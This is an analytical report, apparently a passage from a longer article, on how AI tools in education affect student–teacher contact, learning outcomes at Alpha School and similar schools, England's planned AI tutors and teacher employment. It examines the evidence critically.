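Two large randomised trials compared engagement with and without AI, though neither counted conversations with teachers. *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) studied 5,831 students in a free online programming course. The researchers gave 3,581 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4 and sent them an email announcing it. About two weeks later, 44.1% of this group took an optional exam, compared with 48.4% of the others. Students with access were also 4.6 percentage points less likely to finish that week's homework. Their attendance at weekly class sections, the closest measure of contact, was about three percentage points lower, but this difference could be due to chance given how many outcomes the researchers tested.

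Only 14.2% of the students offered GPT-4 had used it before the exam. For these users alone to account for the drop in exam participation, the chatbot would have had to make them 30 percentage points less likely to take the exam, yet 62.4% of them took it. The email announcing GPT-4 may itself have discouraged some students, perhaps because it described the chatbot as a tool that makes programming easier, which most students today already know.

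*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed 7,200 students between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Instructors designed AI help for their own classes, such as practice tutors and simulated business meetings, and the trial randomized which classes got it first. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 to 0.32 SD. Engagement barely changed (−0.07 SD, 95% interval −0.35 to +0.20).

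Engagement meant attendance or participation in some classes, and homework or time on the course website in others. It didn't include office-hour visits, which may well have fallen. Six of the 25 instructors who used AI described changes in how students sought human help, and one said that "fewer students email me about course logistics or come to my office hours". Fewer emails about deadlines do little harm, but the lost visits may matter more, because Madhav used to get to know his students by working through problems with them.

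### Feeling less connected

For *Hand in Hand*, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group, surveyed 1,030 students and 806 teachers about the 2024–25 school year (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025). Half of the students agreed that the use of AI in lessons made them feel "less connected" to their teacher, which is the most quoted figure on students' feelings. When they don't understand something, 38% would "rather work with AI than work with a teacher".

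| Share of students who agree | Few or no uses of AI at school | Some uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feel less connected to their teacher | 46% | 48% | 56% |
| Would rather work with AI than a teacher | 25% | 38% | 52% |

Students in the first column knew of at most one way their school used AI, yet almost half said its use made them feel less connected. Many students may have been expressing a general dislike of AI in class, or agreeing with a statement that sounded reasonable. The survey didn't measure how often they talked to their teachers.

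The preference for AI over a teacher rises much more steeply with AI use, but a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first. Suppose 50 pupils get on well with their teachers and 50 don't, and using AI doesn't affect these relationships. If ten of the first group and 30 of the second use chatbots, 75% of the users will have a poor relationship with their teachers, compared with a third of the non-users. The difference would arise because pupils with poor relationships were more likely to turn to chatbots, but it could be mistaken for evidence that chatbots had damaged the relationships. A third factor, such as large classes, could also cause both the poor relationships and the chatbot use.

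Such comparisons can be misleading, as the online programming course shows. Offering GPT-4 to randomly chosen students reduced participation, yet among those offered it, 62% of users took the exam, compared with 41% of non-users. A survey comparing these two groups would have suggested that the chatbot kept students engaged. To find out whether AI weakens relationships, researchers would have to question the same students before and after their classes adopt it, ideally with the order of adoption chosen at random.

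Hou, Muthusekaran and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities for *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT*. Students often answered a classmate's question by sending them to a chatbot, and some felt increasingly isolated and demotivated. Even students who have never used AI can lose contact this way, because the friends they used to ask no longer help. Interviews can show how contact is lost, but they don't measure how often it happens.

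Teachers' views on AI provide little evidence about their contact with students. In its 2024 TALIS survey, which covered more than 50 education systems, the OECD asked lower secondary teachers about AI. On average, 40% agreed that it helps them support students individually, according to the OECD's *Teaching for today's world*, but this support could be an easier worksheet or a conversation. The published survey statements about AI don't cover time with students. Education International's *Using Artificial Intelligence* explains that 48% of teachers who don't use AI oppose it in teaching, although the OECD's summary might suggest that the figure covers all teachers.

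### How much relationships matter for learning

Students who get on well with their teachers tend to do better at school. Roorda and colleagues (2011) pooled 99 studies and found a medium to large link between good relationships and students' engagement, and a smaller link with achievement. Part of the link probably exists because motivated students form better relationships with their teachers.

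Studies that come closer to isolating the causal effect suggest it is real but modest. Hill and Jones (2018) used school records from North Carolina and found small gains in test scores when primary pupils had the same teacher for a second time. In a randomised experiment in 50 Houston primary schools, Fryer (2018) had some schools assign teachers to fewer subjects, so each taught more pupils. Test scores fell, possibly because teachers had less contact with each pupil. Both studies concern teachers whom pupils see nearly every day, so a university student who skips a ten-minute visit about a coding error may lose much less.

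### Questions students wouldn't ask a person

Students can also ask teachers fewer questions while more of them get help. Suppose 100 pupils are stuck on 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5. Without AI, 30 ask the teacher and 70 ask no one. With AI, 15 ask the teacher, 60 ask a chatbot and 25 ask no one. Half as many pupils ask the teacher, but the total asking for help rises from 30 to 75. However, the teacher hears from only 15 pupils and may not notice that the whole class struggles with brackets. Four of the 25 instructors in the trial by Li and colleagues tackled this problem by reading the AI's chat records to see where students got stuck.

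In *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support*, Gray and Hobbs (2026) tested a course assistant with 15 British computing students. Beforehand, 62.5% said they sometimes avoided asking for help when they needed it, but 62.5% of 15 isn't a whole number, so some answers may be missing or counted twice. Students saw the assistant as a first step before going to a lecturer. Gray and Hobbs also cite research in which confident students asked for help more often than unconfident ones but benefited less from it. If so, an assistant that gets reluctant students to ask could help those who need it most.

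Students may prefer asking AI even when they don't think its help is better. In *Evaluating AI-Powered Learning Assistants in Engineering Higher Education* (2025), 47% of students felt more comfortable asking the course's AI than people, while 17% rated its help as better than human help and 34% rated it as worse. Physics students interviewed for *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026) used AI partly to avoid pestering teaching assistants with simple questions, but most valued those assistants for checking their models.

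*Understanding How International Students in the U.S. Are Using Conversational AI* (2026) found that students strongly preferred human help but worried about "bothering" people, so they used AI to check or rehearse what they wanted to ask. This could lead to more conversations with staff, or to fewer if students get a good enough answer from the AI while rehearsing. Interviews can't show which happens more often.

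### Where teachers' saved time goes

AI could also increase contact if it saves teachers time and they spend that time with students. In a Gallup poll of 2,232 US public school teachers in March and April 2025, those who used AI weekly estimated that it saved them 5.9 hours a week. The Walton Family Foundation, which commissioned the poll, said teachers "can then reinvest" this time. DevX quotes a stronger claim from the study, that teachers do reinvest it in more personalised teaching, deeper feedback and better communication with parents. But the poll didn't track how teachers spent the week.

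In Laird and colleagues' survey, more than half of teachers agreed that AI gives them more time to interact directly with students. Agreement was highest among teachers who used AI for many purposes, yet students who saw many uses of AI at school were the most likely to feel less connected. The two groups didn't necessarily come from the same schools, but the contrast is a reason not to rely on teachers' impressions alone.

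Even large time savings allow little extra contact with each student when a teacher has many students. A secondary teacher with 120 students who spent all 5.9 hours saved on individual conversations could give each student about three minutes a week. That might be enough to ask a struggling student what went wrong, but it is far shorter than a tutoring session.

The clearest evidence of a benefit to students concerns written feedback. In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), the share of homework submissions that received feedback was 8 to 13 percentage points higher when university teaching assistants had AI-drafted comments, and the feedback was longer. The assistants didn't spend measurably less time on it, so the benefit came from doing more in the same hours. Teachers in the English lesson-planning trials did save time, but nobody recorded how they used it. Unless a school timetables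 the saved time for students, it could just as easily go to paperwork or larger classes.

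## Schools with fewer teachers and the record of teaching jobs

If AI saves teachers time, schools could also employ fewer of them. They could cut posts, leave vacancies unfilled, or keep the posts and change the work. The clearest examples so far are a few schools that have changed the work by using software to teach lessons and hiring other adults to keep pupils motivated. Some schools have also used software to cover vacancies. There is much less evidence that schoolteachers have lost their jobs because of AI.

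### What guides do at Alpha School

The best-known example is Alpha School, a for-profit American network that had 46 private schools in November 2026, according to Krudy and Miller's *Can AI Teach a Day’s Lessons in Two Hours?* Pupils learn core subjects from software for about two hours a day, then attend workshops on skills such as public speaking. *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026) puts enrolment at about 1,500. Tuition is $45,000 to $75,000 a year, according to Axios' *AI-powered Alpha Schools expands to 50 campuses* (2026), although a campus in Brownsville, Texas, charges $10,000.

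Alpha calls the adults "guides". Crossover's job advertisement for guides to the youngest pupils, *Learning Guide*, offers $100,000 a year. Guides spend half the day running workshops and the other half coaching children towards weekly learning targets. They need a degree and at least three years' experience with young children, but no teaching certificate. They don't give academic lessons, write the curriculum or mark papers. If an older pupil expands the bracket wrongly in 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5 and gets x = 7, the software has to correct the mistake, and the guide's job is to help if the pupil wants to give up.

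Alpha's model saves money on staff only if each guide has far more pupils than at its private campuses. A parent's 2025 review of the school, in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review*, found about five pupils per adult. At a salary of $100,000 per guide, that would cost $20,000 per pupil, before software or a building. *This School Will Have Artificial Intelligence Teach Kids (With Some Human Help)* (Schultz, 2025) reports that Alpha's founders planned on 33 pupils per guide for a public online school in Arizona. At that ratio, the same salary would cost about $3,000 per pupil.

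The software also differs from the AI tutors in most of the trials. The parent found no generative AI in the lessons in 2025, and cofounder MacKenzie Price told Krudy and Miller that Alpha uses AI for "personalized lesson plans and assessments, not chatbots". Alpha's results are therefore more relevant to whether children need a trained teacher than to whether a chatbot can teach.

### How Alpha measures "2x" learning

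Alpha claims that its pupils learn at least twice as fast as others. Piper (2026) explains the calculation in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*. Pupils take a standardised test, MAP Growth, more than once a year. Alpha compares each pupil's gain with the median gain of pupils in the same grade who started at the same level. A third grader in the middle of the ranking might be expected to gain 7 points in reading between autumn and winter, so a gain of 14 counts as "2x".

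This ratio becomes meaningless when the expected gain is tiny. A ninth grader at the 90th percentile in reading is expected to gain only 0.23 points between autumn and spring, so a gain of two points, which is within the test's normal random variation, counts as almost 9x. An Alpha parent cited by Piper says the school averages these ratios across pupils. Averaging this ninth grader's 9x with the 1x of a third grader who gained the expected 7 points gives 5x. But together the two pupils gained 9 points when 7.23 were expected, or about 1.2 times the expected gain.

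Even with this measure, only 42% of pupils met the 2x goal in both maths and reading, according to internal data that The New York Times reviewed and Arshad reports. About half of pupils up to eighth grade missed the goal in maths, and about one in five missed it in reading. Among those who started in the bottom half nationally in maths, 37% had met the goal by winter. Twice the median gain is a demanding target, so missing it doesn't mean a pupil learns slowly. The figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many similar pupils at ordinary schools would have reached it.

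Alpha offers prizes for good test results, which may make its pupils try harder on the test than pupils elsewhere. Alpha's pupils may also study for longer than advertised. The parent estimated in 2025 that they studied for closer to three hours a day than two, and guides and parents told Wired that pupils worked late into the night to meet their goals.

### Who gets in

Alpha says its results put it in the top 1% of US schools. Its Alpha School results page even includes commentary written by chatbots, one of which calls the scores "extraordinary". But high scores may reflect "who's attending the school", as Andrew McEachin, who helped develop the MAP tests, says in Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?*

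Besides paying the fees, families have to get through admissions. According to Meyer's *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, applicants spend up to a day or more at the school, must function "within a typical range of ability and independence", and must never have been suspended or expelled. Alpha also looks for children who are "coachable". Meyer has ties to Amplify, another education technology company, but took these conditions from Alpha's own application pages and interviews.

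Comparing pupils who had the same score in September doesn't solve the problem, because a child with ambitious parents may be improving faster than the others and would probably have done so at a different school. Libby Hills, who advises the British government on AI in education, told Krudy and Miller that Alpha's comparisons adjust only for scores at the start of the autumn term. The figures also come from Alpha and cover only part of a school year.

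### The same model with public money

Unbound Academy, the online charter school that opened in Arizona in autumn 2025, is a better test because it is free and can't select its pupils in this way. Meyer compares its first-year results with its promises.

| Share of pupils proficient | English | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level Unbound assumed | 40% | 34% |
| Unbound's target for the first year | 65% | 60% |
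| Unbound's preliminary result | 28% | 10% |
| Arizona average | 42% | 34% |

Meyer concludes that making successful students is far harder than selecting them. The results contradict Alpha's prediction, but they don't show how much Unbound's pupils learned, because the pupils may have started well below the level Alpha assumed. Unbound is also online and planned far fewer adults per pupil than the private campuses have. If Alpha works because of its guides, Unbound's pupils got much less of their help.

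Alpha's other public example also had poor results. Texas Preparatory School, a charter school in Austin that was already at risk of closure, adopted the two-hour model. An Alpha leader told Texas officials that after the change, 50% to 60% of pupils passed state exams. But a Texas Tribune (2026) investigation with ProPublica found that the share reaching the lowest passing level had risen only from 19% to 21%, while the share working at grade level had fallen from 10% to zero. The state closed the school.

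By spring 2026, Alpha had applied to open charter schools in at least ten states, and only Arizona had agreed. Officials doubted that two hours were enough and worried about what would happen to teachers' role. Texas rejected Alpha's charter application in 2025 but then admitted most of Alpha's private campuses in the state to a new voucher programme, which pays private school fees with public money. Schools in the programme must be accredited and give annual standardised tests, among other requirements, but they don't have to show that their teaching works.

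More than 2,600 public school pupils in Texas and South Carolina now use Alpha's platform, according to Arshad. Houston is trying it in two schools, where the superintendent says pupils spent more time on the apps than planned. A district could separate the software's effect from the teacher's by randomly assigning classes to use the software with either a guide or a qualified teacher, then comparing their state test results, with no prizes offered.

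### Two British courses

In September 2024, David Game College, a private school in London, opened a course for 20 students preparing for GCSEs. The school promised in *The Concept* that software would teach all the core subjects and that students "will not have teachers". Learning coaches would monitor their progress. The school's later *Revolutionising Education* lists "one-to-one coaching, small class teaching" alongside the software. The school may have decided that students needed more human teaching, or that parents would pay more readily for it. Experts quoted in AFP's *UK’s first AI classroom without teachers sparks debate* considered the course a possible "outlier".

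Slashdot's *'We Could've Asked ChatGPT'* quotes a Guardian report on 41 University of Staffordshire students who took a coding module as part of a government-funded apprenticeship. They didn't choose to have AI teach them, but for a term they watched AI-generated slides, which an AI voice sometimes read aloud. One student said the university had run the course "in the cheapest way possible" and noted that students could be expelled for handing in AI-generated work.

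This was far more limited than an AI tutor, because a recording can't respond to a student's mistake. But the case suggests one way that teaching could disappear without any redundancies. A university can keep a lecturer on the payroll while students get AI-generated slides and narration, and the employment figures wouldn't change.

### England's AI tutors for poorer pupils

In early 2026, the UK government announced AI tutoring tools that could support up to 450,000 pupils a year on free school meals, which go mainly to children from low-income families. It based this figure on pupils in years 9 to 11, who are about 13 to 16 years old. Computer Weekly mistakenly describes them as aged nine to 11.

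Teachers and companies were to start designing the tools together in summer 2026, and schools should get them by the end of 2027. Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* (2026) reports that the government had chosen six UK companies by June. In July, the government's *AI Classroom Tutors* page still listed the project in its "discovery" phase, with trials in schools to follow. The 450,000 are therefore pupils who could benefit, not pupils already using a tutor. If 40% never logged on, as in the US reading trials, 270,000 would log on at least once.

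The government says the tools will never replace the human connection that teachers provide, but Kenney (2026) reports in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* that tutors fear the tools will lack human oversight. Providing that oversight would take relatively few staff. If each of the 450,000 pupils had an hour a week with the AI, in groups of 15 with one adult, schools would need 30,000 adult hours a week. That is about 1,200 full-time staff at 25 hours each, or one for roughly every 400 teachers in England's state schools.

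England subsidised a large programme of human tutoring after the pandemic, but the funding ended in summer 2024. The government announced its AI tutors more than a year later, so AI can't have caused that loss, but the AI tutors could make the funding less likely to return. Rose Dixon, strategy director of the school group Ark, argues in *AI tutors won’t fix inequality in education* that poorer children need the same things as everyone else, including excellent teaching and adults who know them. Dixon thinks an AI tutor may be most useful for showing the teacher where a pupil is struggling.

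Trials of the government's tools have not yet produced results. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EEF launches three landmark studies* describes three related trials planned for spring and summer 2027. One will test whether guided use of Google's Gemini for maths homework helps 13- and 14-year-olds over six weeks. Another will compare science revision with a guided chatbot, an ordinary one and no AI. The third will test what pupils remember about three weeks after learning biology with or without AI, and whether they can judge when to hand a task to AI. All three concern learning, so even good results wouldn't show whether ministers could employ fewer tutors or teachers.

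### Estonia and El Salvador

Other governments have moved faster. Estonia's AI Leap programme started in September 2025 and planned to give AI tools to about 20,000 upper-secondary students and train about 3,000 teachers in its first year. In December 2025, El Salvador and the AI company xAI announced that xAI's chatbot Grok would reach more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years.

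To detect displacement, either government would need to publish how many teachers its schools employ and how many vacancies they have stopped advertising. El Salvador is especially worth following because, in the earlier trial of maths software there, having a teacher in the room added little. A government short of money might conclude from that result that technical supervisors are enough for ordinary lessons too.

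### Teaching jobs since 2022

Official figures show no sudden fall in teaching jobs since ChatGPT's release. England's state schools employed the equivalent of about 468,000 full-time teachers in November 2022, and about the same number in 2023 and 2024, according to the Department for Education's annual census of school staff. Between 2023 and 2024, nursery and primary schools lost about 2,900 teachers, while secondary and special schools gained about 2,300. Primary schools were losing pupils, which explains the fall in their teacher numbers better than AI does. If AI were displacing teachers, the losses should have appeared first in secondary schools, because older pupils use chatbots more.

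The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of elementary, middle and high school teachers will fall by about 2% between 2024 and 2034, and that the number of teaching assistants will also fall slightly. But the National Center for Education Statistics has projected a drop of about 5% in public school enrolment between 2022 and 2031, which could account for the whole decline without any effect from AI. Federal pandemic aid that schools had used to hire staff also ran out, so job cuts in 2024 and 2025 can't be assumed to result from AI.

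Falling pupil numbers will make it hard to measure how England's AI tutors affect teaching jobs. *'Clear link' between disadvantage and falling school rolls* (Chantler-Hicks, 2026) reports that the most disadvantaged schools are losing pupils at more than twice the rate of the least disadvantaged. These schools will probably also have the most pupils using the government's AI tutors. Their teacher numbers could fall fastest after 2027 because they have fewer pupils, even if the tutors had no effect on staffing.

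A school with 600 pupils and 30 teachers that loses 60 pupils needs 27 teachers to keep the same ratio. If it employs only 25, researchers have to explain the two missing posts. The school may have advertised them and found nobody, which would be a shortage, or it may have lacked the money. The posts would count as displacement only if the school stopped advertising them because pupils could use an AI tutor. Staff censuses rarely record such reasons, so researchers would also need job advertisements and school budgets.

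Some schools have filled vacancies with software for years. Schultz reports that pupils in hard-to-staff subjects learn online while an adult in the room supervises. This practice began before generative AI, and it doesn't show that the software created the vacancies. AI did not create the wider teacher shortage. In OECD countries, the share of pupils whose principals said a lack of teachers was hindering lessons rose from 26% in 2018 to 47% in 2022, according to Education International's *Switching gears* (2026), and nearly all of that rise came before ChatGPT was released.

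Jobs outside schools look more at risk. Chegg, an American company that sells homework help, announced in October 2025 that it would cut 388 jobs, about 45% of its workforce, and blamed AI and a drop in visitors from Google. This is the clearest example of job losses here, though those laid off weren't necessarily tutors. Many private tutors are self-employed, so if parents replace a weekly lesson with a chatbot, the tutor loses hours but isn't counted in redundancy figures.

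### The argument over replacing teachers

The Teacher Task Force, which calls teachers irreplaceable, also warns of "de-professionalisation", in which teachers lose skills because a system makes decisions for them. This could happen even if every teacher kept their job. Alpha's guides are an extreme example, since most of their work doesn't require them to know the subject their pupils are learning.

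The OECD's *Reimagining Teaching in an Accelerating World* (2026), a background report for a summit of education ministers and union leaders, accepts that AI tutors can be effective, even for young children in maths and reading. But it argues that pupils also go to school to learn how to take feedback, earn approval and handle disagreement. They may try harder when they know a person will read their work. The experiment that labelled the same tutor as human or AI gives this some support, though it was small and didn't measure learning.

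Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, disputes the idea that AI is a natural answer to shortages. Unions in its global survey named workload as teachers' biggest work-related problem, and pay is another cause of shortages. On average across OECD countries, only two in five teachers are satisfied with their salaries, and those who are satisfied are 25% less likely to want to leave within five years. Unions have an interest in higher pay, and satisfied teachers may differ from their colleagues in other ways. But if poor conditions drive teachers out, AI tutors could make the shortage worse by letting governments put off improving those conditions.

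AI may even increase the need for teachers. In *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education* (2026), a paper for the same federation, Armand Doucet points out that an essay is no longer good evidence of what a student can do. Teachers therefore have to rely more on watching students work and talking to them. Like oral exams, this takes many hours, so AI may have given teachers more work that it can't easily do for them.

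Alpha's founders argue that the present system already fails many children. Price told Axios that she wants to end the "one-teacher-in-front-of-a-classroom model" because no teacher can meet the needs of 20 or more children at different levels. Carl Hendrick, Alpha's chief learning scientist, told Scientific American that the quality of teaching varies shockingly, even within a school, and that "you can't scale good teaching". A company can update its software in every classroom at once, which can spread mistakes as well as improvements. Former employees told 404 Media that Alpha's AI had produced faulty lesson plans.

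Gerald LeTendre, an education researcher at Penn State, objects that tutoring isn't the same as teaching. He told Axios that AI tutoring can help, but only where pupils also have close contact with a highly qualified teacher. Price agrees, telling Schultz that "you cannot get rid of the human in the classroom", but she and LeTendre disagree about whether that person has to be able to teach maths. A guide may be enough while the software works, but a pupil who still doesn't understand a maths problem after three explanations needs someone who can explain it another way.

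Schools that used guides instead of teachers would still need many adults. Joe Liemandt, Alpha's principal, wants to reach a billion children. That would take about 30 million guides at 33 children per guide, or 67 million at 15 per guide, the largest group size mentioned in Alpha's job advertisement. The higher figure is close to the 73 million primary and secondary teachers the world had in 2022.
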